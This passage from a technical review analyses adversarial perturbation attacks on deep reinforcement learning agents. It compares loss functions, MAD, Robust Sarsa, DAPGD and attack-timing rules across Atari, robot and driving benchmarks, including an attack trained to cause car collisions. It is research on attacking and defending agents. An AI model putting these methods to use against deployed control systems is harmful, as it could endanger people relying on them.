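O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that the relation can hold only approximately with a neural network. They still built a learning algorithm that converts the policy's probabilities into action-values and improves those with Q-learning. It had the best score in 34 Atari games, compared with 10 for Q-learning and 7 for A3C. This is encouraging for an attacker, but the evidence is indirect because the extra Q-learning changes what the probabilities mean, and ordinary agents train without it.

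### Comparing the three losses

Wang compared the three losses on PPO agents for three Atari games. Each attack could change a pixel by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255 and took seven steps of projected gradient descent from a random starting point within that limit. Starting from the clean frame would work less well because the gradient of the cross-entropy there equals the gradient of the policy's entropy, so the first step would only make the agent's choice of action more random. The table shows the average return of ordinary agents over 2,500 episodes, 500 for each of five trained agents.

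| Attack | Boxing | Space Invaders | Carnival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.4 | 2,836 | 4,387 |
| Random noise | 98.7 | 2,846 | 4,389 |
| Away from the likeliest action | 11.2 | 133 | 766 |
| Toward the least likely action | −8.9 | 68 | 524 |
| Full cross-entropy | −5.7 | 63 | 542 |

Random noise of the same size had essentially no effect, so the direction of the perturbation caused the damage. All three losses produced perturbations in harmful directions, including the loss that relies only on the weaker assumption.

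The two losses that use the lower ranks of the policy did more damage in every game. In Boxing, they turned a narrow win into a defeat. This suggests that the unlikely actions were worse than the second most likely action, although steadily pushing the agent toward any one action might also do more harm than pushing it away from the most likely one. Wang didn't test a randomly chosen target, which would have separated the two explanations.

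Pushing toward the least likely action beat Wang's attack in Boxing and Carnival. The margins are small in all three games, and the paper's table doesn't show how much the five agents differed. There is no good evidence that the full cross-entropy is better than the simpler target for ordinary agents at this budget.

The table also can't show whether probabilities are as good a guide as action-values. Wang credits the attack toward the worst action to Pattanaik and colleagues, but they find that action with a value network. Wang instead takes the action with the lowest probability, arguing that the softmax relation makes it the action with the lowest value too. All three attacks therefore relied on the policy alone, and none of the results tests the softmax relation against measured values.

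As printed, Wang's algorithm also has the wrong sign, so it would reduce the cross-entropy and steer the agent back to its usual actions. The code is very unlikely to have contained the same error, given the damage shown in the table.

### When fewer actions are reachable

The ranking changed when Wang tested three kinds of agent that had trained under attack. ATPA, Wang's own defence, perturbs the agent's observations with the cross-entropy attack throughout training. StageWise adds perturbations only after the first third of training. DataAugment perturbs a growing share of the observations, up to half.

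Across three defences and three games, the full cross-entropy did the most damage in seven of the nine combinations. Pushing away from the likeliest action came first in the other two, by tiny margins. Pushing toward the least likely action never came first and was the weakest of the three in seven combinations, once by only 0.01. The clearest differences were in two of these combinations:

| Attack | StageWise agents, Space Invaders | DataAugment agents, Boxing |
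| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,408 | 96.9 |
| Away from the likeliest action | 2,148 | 84.2 |
| Toward the least likely action | 2,250 | 94.1 |
| Full cross-entropy | 1,975 | 82.7 |

The reversal probably occurs because a defended agent has fewer reachable actions, so an attack aimed only at the least likely one will often achieve little. An attack that uses the full cross-entropy still gains from any shift toward a less likely action. No attack achieved much against ATPA, and the largest drop was about 6 per cent, in Space Invaders.

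Sun and colleagues instead limited the attacker to budgets between 0.0002 and 0.001 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, which are 16 to 78 times smaller than Wang's. Their study introduced a learned adversary and used the simpler attacks as baselines, so the researchers had no obvious stake in how those baselines ranked. The table shows average scores for ordinary DQN agents over 1,000 episodes.

| Game | No attack | Random noise | Away from the top action | Toward the lowest action-value | MAD |
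| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boxing | 96 | 95 | 53 | 88 | 95 |
| Pong | 21 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 15 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 36,074 |
| Freeway | 34 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 22 |
| Seaquest | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 5,718 |
| Alien | 1,623 | 1,650 | 819 | 938 | 869 |
| Tutankham | 227 | 221 | 30 | 88 | 130 |

Lowering the top action's probability did more damage than aiming for the lowest action-value in six of the seven games. Pattanaik and colleagues found the opposite on small control tasks, where their attack also checked the value of each candidate before using it. A DQN's probabilities are a softmax of its action-values, so the higher damage doesn't mean that probabilities contain more information. The two attacks use the same numbers and differ in their target. With such a small budget, the second-best action is often the only one the attack can make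 the agent choose, and the loss of Huang and colleagues pushes the agent almost directly toward it. In RoadRunner, aiming for the lowest value did more damage, but its results varied enormously from episode to episode.

Together with Wang's results, this suggests that an attacker should push the agent toward the worst action when the budget is large and away from the best action when it is small. The evidence is at most suggestive, because the two studies used different kinds of agent and different code.

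MAD's weak results are harder to explain by its target, which for a confident policy is nearly the same as lowering the top action's probability. On agents trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, MAD was again weaker than the loss of Huang and colleagues in five of six games. In Breakout, MAD reduced the score from 356 to 304, while the loss of Huang and colleagues reduced it to 86. The search may be the cause, because the gradient of MAD's objective is zero at the clean frame. Better searching also helped the loss of Huang and colleagues. A version with momentum, which Sun and colleagues credit to Korkmaz, lowered the average score further in 12 of the 13 combinations of game and algorithm and tied in the other.

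## When a likely action is not a good one

An attacker who works only from action probabilities assumes that the actions an agent prefers are worth more than the actions it avoids. How much value the agent loses in one state depends on how much probability a perturbation moves and on where that probability goes:

value lost = D × (value of the actions that lose probability − value of the actions that gain it).

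When an attack changes the agent's action probabilities, the agent loses D × (average value of the actions that lose probability − average value of the actions that gain it). D is the total variation distance, the share of probability that moves. Both averages use true action-values, weighted by how much probability each action loses or gains. If 0.4 of the probability moves from an action worth 10 to one worth 9, the agent loses 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If it moves to an action worth 4, the agent loses 2.4. The attacker can calculate D from the policy, but the difference between the averages depends on the environment. Action probabilities are a poor guide to this difference in at least five situations.

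### Agents that prefer bad actions

Suppose a racing agent that has only trained on the track ends up on the grass. Steering back is worth 8, braking 6 and accelerating 3, but the policy gives accelerating a probability of 0.7, braking 0.2 and steering back 0.1, for an expected value of 4.1. An attacker who lowers the probability of accelerating to 0.1 may raise braking to 0.5 and steering back to 0.4, which increases the expected value to 6.5. An attack can itself force the agent off the track, and if it then keeps lowering the probability of the most likely action, it may help the agent recover.

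A badly trained agent may prefer bad actions in every state. Wang's ATPA defence attacks the agent from the start of its training, when the policy may be unrelated to the action-values, so the attack is not guaranteed to lower the return. Wang accepts this and relies on the policy and the action-values becoming aligned as training continues.

Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents while attacking them for half or all of the training steps, and the training mostly failed. Ordinary agents earned rewards of more than 3,000 in Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d. The table lists the failed agents' rewards, including those under MAD, the attack that changes the agent's action as much as it can.

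| Task | Training steps under attack | No attack | Random noise | MAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | half | 174 | 141 | 42 |
| Hopper | all | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Humanoid | half | 234 | 240 | 148 |
| Humanoid | all | 141 | 142 | 140 |
| Walker2d | half | −11.0 | −11.0 | −10.8 |
| Walker2d | all | −113 | −111 | −112 |

The attack clearly lowered the reward of two of these agents and made almost no difference to the other four. An agent can therefore play very badly and still prefer better actions than the ones an attacker would substitute.

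The clearest sign that an attack can raise reward comes from a much better agent. Sun and colleagues attacked an Ant agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' defence, and its average reward rose from 4,292 to 4,662 under MAD. Single episodes varied by more than this difference, but each average covers 50 episodes, so the difference is about four times its standard error if the episodes were independent. Random noise raised the reward even further, to 4,986. Apparently the agent's usual actions were not its best ones, and almost any disturbance improved them. A learned adversary with the same budget still drove the agent's reward down to −1,296.

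### Agents that are almost certain

When a policy gives one action nearly all the probability, the order of the other actions' probabilities may have very little to do with their values. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 9 and 4, and the policy gives the second a probability of one in a million and the third one in 100,000. An attacker who aims for the least likely action picks the second, which is worth only 1 less than the best action, although the third is worth 6 less.

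Training does little to correct such a mistake. In a policy-gradient agent with a softmax output, the average push on an action's score is proportional to

π(a|s) × A(s,a),

the action's probability times its advantage. An action with a probability of one in 100,000 gets one 50,000th of the push that it would get at a probability of one half with the same advantage. The order of the unlikely actions can therefore stay roughly as it was when the agent became confident, perhaps before it had learned how bad each of them was. Wang's agents trained for 100 million steps. If an action had a probability of one in 100,000 throughout, an agent would have taken it about 1,000 times, spread over every situation in the game.

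The soft-max relation still ranks actions correctly at low probabilities. With μ = 0.1, action-values of 10, 9 and 4 would give the second action a probability of about 0.00005 and the third about 10⁻²⁶. But no agent will ever sample an action with a probability of 10⁻²⁶, so its experience can't keep that probability accurate.

An attack that lowers the top action's probability uses only the top rank, so it is unaffected if the lower ranks are uninformative. Attacks that use the lower ranks are affected, including Wang's cross-entropy attack, where taking logarithms magnifies the difference between probabilities of one in a million and one in 100,000 to 2.3. This argument is based on how agents learn, and the nearest evidence, which is indirect, points the other way. Pushing Wang's ordinary Atari agents towards their least likely action did more damage than pushing them away from their most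 likely one, so the lower ranks of those policies probably carried some information.

### Actions of nearly equal value

A robot can often pass an obstacle on either side. If it goes left with probability 0.9, and the left route is worth 10 and the right 9.99, an attack that reverses the probabilities shifts 0.8 of the probability to the right route but lowers the robot's expected return by only 0.008.

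*Minimalistic Attacks* argues from Bellman's principle of optimality that if an attack changes the agent's chosen action at any point, the rest of the episode will yield a sub-optimal total reward. The principle requires that whatever an optimal agent does after its first action also be optimal for the state it has reached, but it allows more than one optimal course of action. When two actions tie, switching between them loses no reward, and when they nearly tie, the loss may be too small to matter.

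Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, treat near-ties as common in practice. Their example is a navigation task with several paths to the goal. In Korkmaz's experiment with forced actions, an ordinary BankHeist agent kept nearly half its score even when it often had to take its second choice, which suggests that many second choices are adequate.

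Two actions that are nearly equal in value may not stay that way. Ten metres from the obstacle, left and right are worth almost the same, and switching the robot from one to the other is harmless if it then keeps to its new side. If the attacker switches it back and forth at every step, the robot drives straight towards the obstacle. Once it is close, its previous choice matters because turning back across the front of the obstacle risks a collision. Shifting the same amount of probability between the actions does far more harm there than at ten metres, but D alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

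### Games that call for mixed play

In some games the best policy is random, because a predictable player loses to an opponent who has worked out the pattern. Suppose a penalty taker scores with these probabilities:

| Shot | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Right | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Left and right are from the penalty taker's point of view. At equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, the penalty taker shoots left three times in four and the goalkeeper dives left five times in eight. Shots to either side then score with the same probability: 0.625 × 0.6 + 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.675 for the left, and 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.3 = 0.675 for the right.

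The penalty taker shoots left three times as often as right, but the two shots must be equally good, because otherwise the penalty taker would always choose the better one. The probabilities reflect how to stay unpredictable to the goalkeeper, not which shot is better. An attacker who makes the agent always shoot right moves three quarters of the probability without changing how often the agent scores.

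This holds only while the goalkeeper keeps to the same mixture. A goalkeeper who notices the change will always dive right, and the scoring rate falls to 0.3. If the attacker had made the agent always shoot left, the goalkeeper would always dive left, and the rate would fall only to 0.6. So an attack on a mixed policy can do serious damage through the opponent's response, and that damage can't be predicted from the agent's probabilities or from its action-values against a fixed opponent.

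This case is also theoretical. The Atari experiments cannot test it because the opponents in Pong and Boxing are fixed programs that do not learn to exploit a predictable player.

### Continuous actions

Agents for simulated robots usually draw each action from a normal distribution centred on the network's output m. The logarithm of its density is

log π(a|s) = constant − (a − m)²/(2σ²),

where σ is the spread of the distribution. It falls off equally on both sides of m. If the soft-max relation held, the action-value would have to be a symmetrical hill with its peak at m.

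Real action-values are often lopsided around the best action. Suppose a car is driving along a ledge with a rock wall on its left and a drop on its right, and its usual steering, worth 10, keeps it in the middle. Steering 0.2 further left scrapes the wall and is worth 9.5. Steering 0.15 further right sends the car over the edge and is worth 0. If the attacker can cause either change but no larger one, the left turn is the less likely action because it is further from the usual steering. An attacker who chooses the less likely action therefore steers left, which loses the agent 0.5, although steering right would have lost it 10.

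The spread does carry some information about value. An agent that learns a small σ for one joint and a large σ for another has probably found that the first joint needs more precision. If the spreads are 0.1 and 0.5, a change of 0.1 in the first joint adds 1 to the squared distance and the same change in the second adds 0.04, so the attack concentrates on the first. But the PPO agents Zhang and colleagues trained use the same spreads in every state, so the spreads can't reflect a need for precision that arises only on the ledge.

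This may be why MAD did no more damage than random noise to Zhang and colleagues' Walker2d agent, although Robust Sarsa was very effective against it. The comparison doesn't show how often perturbations could have pushed the action in either direction, the one that loses little reward or the one that loses a lot.

### The conditions of the soft-max argument

Wang's proof that an attacker can replace action-values with log-probabilities assumes an optimal policy, an entropy floor that binds in every state, and positive probabilities for all actions.

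The policy only has to be optimal among policies with at least a given amount of entropy, but the racing agent on the grass doesn't meet even this condition. Wang expects test-time policies to meet it often, which is plausible for a game the agent has mastered but less plausible for states it has rarely visited.

The entropy floor is the hardest condition to defend. Wang's list of training settings contains no such floor, so C, the required entropy in a state, can only be the entropy that the finished policy has there. But that policy may not be the best one with that entropy. For three actions with values of 10, 9 and 4, probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.002 give an expected value of 9.72. Swapping the last two probabilities leaves the entropy unchanged but lowers the expected value to about 8.4 and makes the worst action the second most likely. An entropy bonus during training pushes the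 agent towards the right order, as O'Donoghue and colleagues' derivation shows, but only if training has run long enough for the updates to settle.

Wang rules out a floor that does not bind, because all the actions would then have the same value. But the penalty taker's two shots have the same value, and the robot's two routes can too. In such states the log-probabilities still differ, so the attacker would wrongly infer that the values differ.

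The proof requires each action probability to be both positive and accurate. Positivity is easy to get, because a softmax output is never exactly zero before rounding, but it is also the condition that helps the attacker least. For actions the agent almost never takes, accurate probabilities are much harder to get than positive ones.

The direct test already suggested for learned action-values, forcing each action in turn from the same restored state, would also test the soft-max relation. If the relation holds, a plot of the measured values against the log-probabilities in each state should be a straight line with slope μ.

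### Changing the action distribution as much as possible

The main alternative is to stop relying on the order of the actions and aim for the largest change in the action distribution, as MAD does. For normal distributions with fixed spreads, MAD maximises

Σⱼ [(mⱼ(s) − mⱼ(s+δ)) / σⱼ]²,

where mⱼ is the average action for joint j and σⱼ its spread. DDPG agents have no spread, so the attacker sets every σⱼ to 1.

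The gradient is zero at the clean observation, so Zhang and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to the gradient at every step. When the budget limits the change to each number in the observation separately, their procedure takes a small step in the direction of the noisy gradient's sign and clips the result to the permitted range. The noise alone determines the first step, and the gradient guides the later ones.

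The attack needs no critic, no rewards and no assumption about which actions are good, but it also has no information about which actions are bad. For an agent that always takes the action with the highest value, the total variation distance is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes, so every change of action counts as a complete success.

### What the bound on lost return proves

The theorem behind MAD bounds the loss of return by a constant times the largest D in any state. The proof builds on a result by Achiam and colleagues that bounds the difference in return between any two policies. Changing the action probabilities alters the expected immediate reward by at most 2D times the largest reward. The changed actions also lead the agent to different states, where it earns different rewards, and this second effect accounts for almost all of the constant when γ is close to 1.

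The theorem is useful to a defender, who can limit the harm from any attack by training an agent so that no perturbation changes its actions much. Zhang and colleagues' defences are based on this idea. An attacker would need the reverse, that a large change in actions does a lot of harm. This does not follow from the theorem, because the new actions may earn about as much reward as the old ones.

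The performance difference formula shows what the bound leaves out. If Dₜ is the share of probability moved at step t and gₜ is the gap in value between the actions that lose it and the actions that gain it, then

return lost = E[D₀g₀ + γD₁g₁ + γ²D₂g₂ + …],

where the expectation runs over the states the attacked agent visits. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, action-values lie between −100 and 100, so no gap can exceed 200. The discount factors add up to 100. The loss is therefore at most 20,000 times the largest D, almost the same as the theorem's constant, 19,802. In effect, the theorem assumes that every bit of probability moves from the best conceivable action to the worst conceivable one.

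In most tasks the gaps are far smaller. If they never exceed 0.5, an attacker who changes every action completely can lower the return by at most 50. If all actions are worth the same, the loss is zero at any D. If the agent prefers bad actions, some gaps are negative and the return rises. Even in the three-state example where the adversary eliminates an optimal agent's entire return, the loss is only 100.

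A theorem by Sun and colleagues supports part of the reasoning behind MAD. They prove that, in the set of policies that perturbations within the budget can produce, at least one strongest attack lies on the outer edge, where the attacker can push no further in the same direction. Pushing as far as possible is therefore a sound strategy once the attacker has chosen a direction. But MAD also chooses the direction by maximising the change in action probabilities, and Sun and colleagues prove that this can miss the strongest attack. For example, if MAD can move either 0.6 of the probability to an action that is worse by 0.1, or 0.2 to an action that is worse by 6, it chooses the first, and the agent loses 0.06 on average instead of 1.2.

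Attackers can often choose among several large changes to an agent's action distribution. Wang ran the cross-entropy attack from 50 random starting points in each of 50,000 game states and compared the resulting action distributions. For ordinary agents, two starting points in the same state could lead to very different distributions, even after training had converged. An attacker can't determine which distribution does the most harm from the size of the change alone.

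### How much damage a large change does

MAD often works well despite these objections. The table shows Sun and colleagues' average rewards for ordinary PPO agents over 50 episodes. The last column shows Robust Sarsa, which uses a specially trained critic to find the harmful direction.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 |
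| Walker | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 |

In HalfCheetah and Ant, the MAD attack removed about 70 per cent or more of the reward. A well-trained agent's usual action is probably close to the best one, so a large change in almost any direction lowers the reward. Knowing which direction was more harmful made attacks more effective in all four tasks.

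Against defended agents, knowing the direction gave an advantage more consistently than MAD did damage. Sun and colleagues tested three defences on the same four tasks. MAD lowered the reward by more than 10 per cent in three of the twelve combinations, and Robust Sarsa did so in ten. Robust Sarsa lowered the reward more than MAD in eleven. Zhang and colleagues' own defence, one of the three, penalises during training the same distance that MAD maximises, so MAD is a weak test of an agent trained this way. In HalfCheetah, MAD lowered this agent's reward only from 3,632 to 3,624, while the learned adversary lowered it to 2,512.

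Zhang and colleagues also combined the two attacks by minimising a weighted sum of the critic's value and the negative of MAD's divergence. They tried several weights and reported the most damaging.

| Task | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
| Humanoid | 1,140 | 1,036 | 884 |

Adding the critic's direction to MAD made the attack much more effective in Walker2d and considerably more effective in Hopper. Adding MAD's distance to the critic-based attack made little difference, except perhaps in Humanoid, and some of the gain there may come from choosing the weight after seeing the results.

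### Using the whole distribution

Duan and colleagues start from a practical weakness in attacks on agents that draw their actions at random. A common approach, borrowed from image classification, is to draw one action from the clean policy and one from the perturbed policy, then change the observation to increase the squared difference between them. Much of that difference is due to chance. Suppose a perturbation has moved the average action from 0 to 0.1 and the spread is 0.5. The action drawn from the perturbed policy will still be lower than the one from the clean policy about 44 per cent of the time, and when it is, the gradient pushes the average back towards 0.

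Their attack, distribution-aware projected gradient descent (DAPGD), compares the distributions themselves. It maximises the Bhattacharyya distance,

−ln ∫ √(π(a|s+δ) · π(a|s)) da,

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as their overlap shrinks. The attack begins with a small random perturbation to avoid the zero gradient at the clean observation, and then takes 50 or 100 signed gradient steps.

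The victims were TRPO agents that control a simulated racing car's velocity and steering in three tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of environments for research on safe reinforcement learning. In Goal the car drives to a target, in Circle it follows a circular path, and in Button it activates buttons. The attacks could change each sensor reading by up to 0.1. The table gives average rewards over 1,000 episodes in three independent experiments. For each attack, it shows the result for the more damaging of the two step counts.

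| Attack | Goal | Circle | Button |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.0 | 42.1 | 9.1 |
| PGD on sampled actions | 23.0 | 40.9 | 7.0 |
| TPGD, the strongest rival | 20.3 | 33.8 | 6.5 |
| DAPGD | 20.0 | 33.4 | 5.4 |

Duan and colleagues report that DAPGD lowered the reward most in all three tasks, by an average of 18.67 per cent more than the best rival. Most of this average comes from Button, where the drop was 45 per cent larger. The drop was 6.5 per cent larger in Goal, which is within the variation between experiments, and 4.8 per cent larger in Circle. TPGD's strength also supports comparing distributions, because its original version, for image classifiers, maximises the KL divergence between clean and perturbed outputs.

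Agents trained against a 50-step PGD attack were harder to damage. Duan and colleagues put DAPGD's advantage against these agents at 25.38 per cent. They appear to have measured each drop from the agents' reward under the PGD attack used in training. Measured this way, the drops are small, from 24.7 to 21.2 in Goal and from 39.9 to 37.9 in Circle, which makes differences between attacks look large in percentage terms.

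The choice of distance probably matters less than the paper suggests. In Button, the Bhattacharyya distance did more damage than the KL divergence and two other measures. But for normal distributions with the same fixed spread, the Bhattacharyya distance is a quarter of the KL divergence, so their gradients have the same signs, and an attack that uses only those signs takes the same steps with either. Unless the spread of these agents' actions varied with the observation, DAPGD is nearly the same attack as MAD, and the difference in damage came from chance or details of the code.

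Duan and colleagues' point about near-optimal actions also counts against their own objective, because sending the car along a different route to the goal can change its action distribution completely while barely reducing its reward. None of the rival attacks used a value estimate, so the experiments show that comparing whole distributions works better than comparing single samples, but not whether a larger change does more harm than a well-aimed one. In the 2026 tests on DreamerV3, DAPGD changed the agent's action probabilities in Crafter far more than CIVA did but reduced its reward much less. The racing results might also leave out some of the worst outcomes, because Safety Gymnasium records contact with hazards as a cost separate from the reward, and Duan and colleagues report only the reward.

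## Choosing when to attack

An attacker that perturbs every observation only has to compare actions within the current state. One that can attack only a few times per episode must also compare states, so it needs a proxy whose values are comparable across states. Suppose the best and worst actions are worth 1.0 and 0.9 in one state and 100 and 50 in another. If the proxy only ranks the actions correctly within each state, the attacker can tell which action to force, but not that forcing it does 500 times as much damage in the second state.

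In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) posed the problem as choosing bₜ at each step, where 1 means attack and 0 means no attack. They limited the total number of attacks to Γ because frequent perturbations are easier to detect. An episode of L steps has 2^L possible schedules, and the attacker has to decide at each step before seeing later ones. Most methods therefore score the current state and attack when the score passes a threshold.

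For an attacker with a single attack, the ideal score is the loss from the forced action, V(s) − Qπ(s,a). This is exact because no other attack follows. If the agent always takes its best action, the most it can lose is the gap between its highest and lowest action-values. With several attacks, this gap is only an approximation because each attack changes the states that follow.

### Three early timing rules

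Lin and colleagues called their method the strategically timed attack. It scores a state by how strongly the agent prefers its favourite action to its least favourite:

c(s) = maxₐ π(a|s) − minₐ π(a|s).

The attacker acts when c(s) is at least β, a threshold set in advance. The reasoning is that a well-trained agent strongly prefers one action when the choice matters and has no preference when a wrong move would do little harm. In the Pong example, a perturbation at step 84, when the ball is near the paddle, makes the agent move down instead of up and miss. A perturbation at step 25, when the ball is far away, has no effect on the reward. For a DQN, the attack uses the same soft-max as Huang and colleagues, also at a temperature of 1. At the chosen steps, the attacker pushes the agent towards its least preferred action.

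Lin and colleagues attacked A3C and DQN agents playing Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command. They varied β and recorded the reward and the share of steps attacked. On average, attacking 25 per cent of the steps lowered the reward as much as attacking all of them. This shows that most attacks in a continuous campaign are unnecessary. It is weaker evidence that the score is a good way to choose those steps, because they didn't test attacks on a randomly chosen quarter of the steps.

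In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) used the critic to time attacks on an A3C agent playing Pong. They attacked only when the critic's estimated state-value on the clean frame exceeded 1.4, reasoning that the agent was then close to winning a reward. The attack moved the policy away from its preferred action, with a budget of 0.001 per pixel. Perturbing about 120 frames per episode this way did much more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, which came to about 125 per episode.

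That comparison controls for the number of attacks but not their spacing. State-values usually change gradually, so the frames above the threshold probably came in runs, and several wrong moves in a row displace the paddle further than one wrong move in every ten. Attacking in runs of the same length at random times would have separated the effect of spacing from the effect of choosing frames by state-value. The ARB4WM benchmark by Zhang, Tan and colleagues still uses fixed schedules, which require no proxy.

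Kos and Song also found a way to save computation without choosing when to attack. They computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the nine frames in between, which did as much damage as computing a new one for every frame. This method could suit an attacker who is short of computing power but not worried about detection.

Qu and colleagues' *Minimalistic Attacks* assumes an attacker who can query the policy but cannot see its weights. The attacker computes the normalised entropy ζ, which is the entropy of the action probabilities divided by its largest possible value, and attacks when ζ is below a threshold. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates the best candidates, searches for a few pixels to change.

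Qu and colleagues tested agents trained with four algorithms on six Atari games. Their most striking result was in Breakout, where changing one pixel in each of about six frames cut a DQN agent's score from 224 to 13.7. Six frames is about 1 per cent of the average episode, which they put at 535 frames. A PPO agent's score also fell sharply after attacks on 27 frames. These counts are low partly because the agent loses a life each time it misses the ball, so a successful attack shortens the episode and leaves fewer frames to attack. Like Lin and colleagues, Qu and colleagues did not compare their chosen frames with random ones.

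### Why confidence doesn't measure what is at stake

Both the preference score and the entropy measure how concentrated the agent's action probabilities are. Under the soft-max relation, this concentration depends on the difference between action-values, divided by μ, and μ can vary between states. The two states from the beginning of this section show the effect of this variation for an agent that always takes its more likely action.

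| | State A | State B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action-values | 1.0 and 0.9 | 100 and 50 |
| μ | 0.01 | 50 |
| Action probabilities | 0.99995 and 0.00005 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| Preference score | 0.9999 | 0.46 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.0007 | 0.84 |
| Loss if forced to take the worse action | 0.1 | 50 |

An attacker with a preference threshold of 0.9, or an entropy threshold of 0.5, attacks in state A but not in state B. If the agent sampled its actions from its action probabilities, the loss in B would be 36.6 instead of 50, because the agent sometimes takes the worse action anyway. That loss would still be much larger than the loss in A. Taking logarithms doesn't help, because the log probabilities differ by 10 in A and by 1 in B, and the attacker cannot convert either difference into reward without μ.

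If training used the same entropy bonus α everywhere and the relation held exactly, μ would equal α in every state and differences in log-probability would rank states correctly. Differences in probability would still barely distinguish a small loss from a large one. With α = 0.01, the value Huang and colleagues used for A3C, two actions whose values differ by 0.1 already have a preference score of 0.9999, and a difference of 1 gives a score so close to 1 that a computer stores it as 1. The log-probabilities would still differ, but they depend on tiny probabilities, which are the ones training leaves least accurate.

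A DQN has no such unknown μ, because the attacker picks the temperature. With two actions, a larger difference in value then always gives a higher score, up to rounding, but with three or more it can give a lower one. For example, action-values of 10, 10 and 0 give a preference score of 0.50, while 3, 0 and 0 give 0.86, because the two equally good actions in the first state split the probability. The attacker therefore prefers the state where the agent can lose 3 over the one where it can lose 10.

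Atari games routinely produce ties between actions that have the same effect. Kos and Song point out that Pong has six actions but only three distinct effects: up, down and nothing. An agent that urgently needs to move up may split its probability between two identical "up" actions. This lowers its preference score from nearly 1 to about 0.5 and raises its normalised entropy from nearly 0 to 0.39, even though moving up matters just as much as before.

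The fixed temperature is also a problem when action-values are on a small scale. In Pong and Seaquest, Qu and colleagues found that their DQN agents' scores stayed high until the entropy threshold was close to 1. They attribute this to the conversion from action-values to probabilities, which left few frames below the threshold. If the action-values in a state differ by only a few tenths, a soft-max at a temperature of 1 gives the actions almost equal probabilities, so the entropy is high even when the choice of action matters.

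### State-values and action-value gaps

A state-value keeps the scale of the reward, but it measures how well the agent is doing rather than how much depends on its next action. Suppose the two available actions are worth 100 and 99 in one state, and 10 and 0 in another. An attacker who waits for a high state-value attacks in the first state and reduces the agent's expected reward by 1, when attacking in the second would have reduced it by 10. In Pong, the state-value is high once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, but by then no action can affect the point. When the agent is struggling to save a point, the state-value may be low even though a lot depends on its next action.

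The gap between the highest and lowest action-values, maxₐ Q̂(s,a) − minₐ Q̂(s,a), preserves the scale of the action-values and doesn't change when actions are duplicated. For states A and B, it is 0.1 and 50, which are the actual losses. None of the three early studies used it. An attacker can compute it directly from the outputs of a DQN, but not from those of an A3C or PPO agent.

Comparing gaps across states also requires more accurate estimates than choosing an action within one state. An error shared by all the actions in a state still cancels. But doubling every estimate in one state doubles its gap and may lead the attacker to choose the wrong state, even though the choice of action there stays the same. If every estimate is within e of the truth, each gap can be off by up to 2e. The state with the largest estimated gap can then be up to 4e worse for the attacker than the best state,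 twice the maximum shortfall when choosing an action within a state.

Training also tends to leave the values of rarely tried actions too low, which makes the gap between the best and worst actions look too wide. An attacker that searches a whole episode for the widest gap therefore has hundreds of chances to mistake an underestimated action for a harmful one.

A wide gap also doesn't help if the attacker can't make the agent take the bad action. The agent's best action may have its largest lead in the states where the choice matters most, and a small perturbation is least likely to change the agent's choice there. The attacker can account for this by first computing a perturbation, finding the action a′ it would produce, and scoring the state by V̂(s) − Q̂(s,a′). This requires searching for a perturbation at every step, but only the perturbations the attacker applies can be detected.

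Some attackers target states where the choice of action matters little. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes attackers who try to stay hidden by waiting until the variance among the action-values is low, the opposite of Lin and colleagues' rule. It also criticises both kinds of rule for relying on hand-set thresholds.

### Learning the timing from results

Later methods have mostly replaced the agent's own outputs with a separate measure of damage. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes two such methods. One of them, the critical point attack, predicts where each possible short sequence of forced actions would lead, and attacks if the outcome differs enough from the undisturbed one. For a simulated racing car, the measure is the distance from the centre of the road. The attack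 needed one step in the racing simulation and two in Pong and Breakout.

This attack can work without rewards, but it needs a definition of damage for each task. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tried using predicted reward instead and found it inaccurate over longer predictions. As printed, their damage score is the absolute difference between the two outcomes, so steering a badly placed car back to the centre would also count as damage. Their other method, the antagonist attack, needs no task-specific measure but learns when to attack from the agent's reward. It needed fewer than five attack steps on four simulated robot tasks.

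Two recent attacks on driving agents use collisions as the training signal. In *Less is More* (2024), Fan, Lei and colleagues trained an adversary with PPO to decide at each step whether to attack and which acceleration to induce. Its inputs are the victim's observation, the victim's intended action and the number of attacks left. The victim's reward was its speed minus a penalty for crashing. They argue that reversing this reward might teach the adversary to slow the car down, so they set the adversary's reward to 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

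The table shows the results for a PPO agent making a left turn across traffic, over 100 episodes of at most 30 steps. The attacks used the fast gradient sign method.

| Attack | Steps attacked | Collision rate | Speed (m/s) | Victim's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 10% | 13.1 | 25.7 |
| Random target action | 25.8 | 46% | 9.8 | 16.9 |
| Learned target, every step | 17.4 | 98% | 13.6 | 14.8 |
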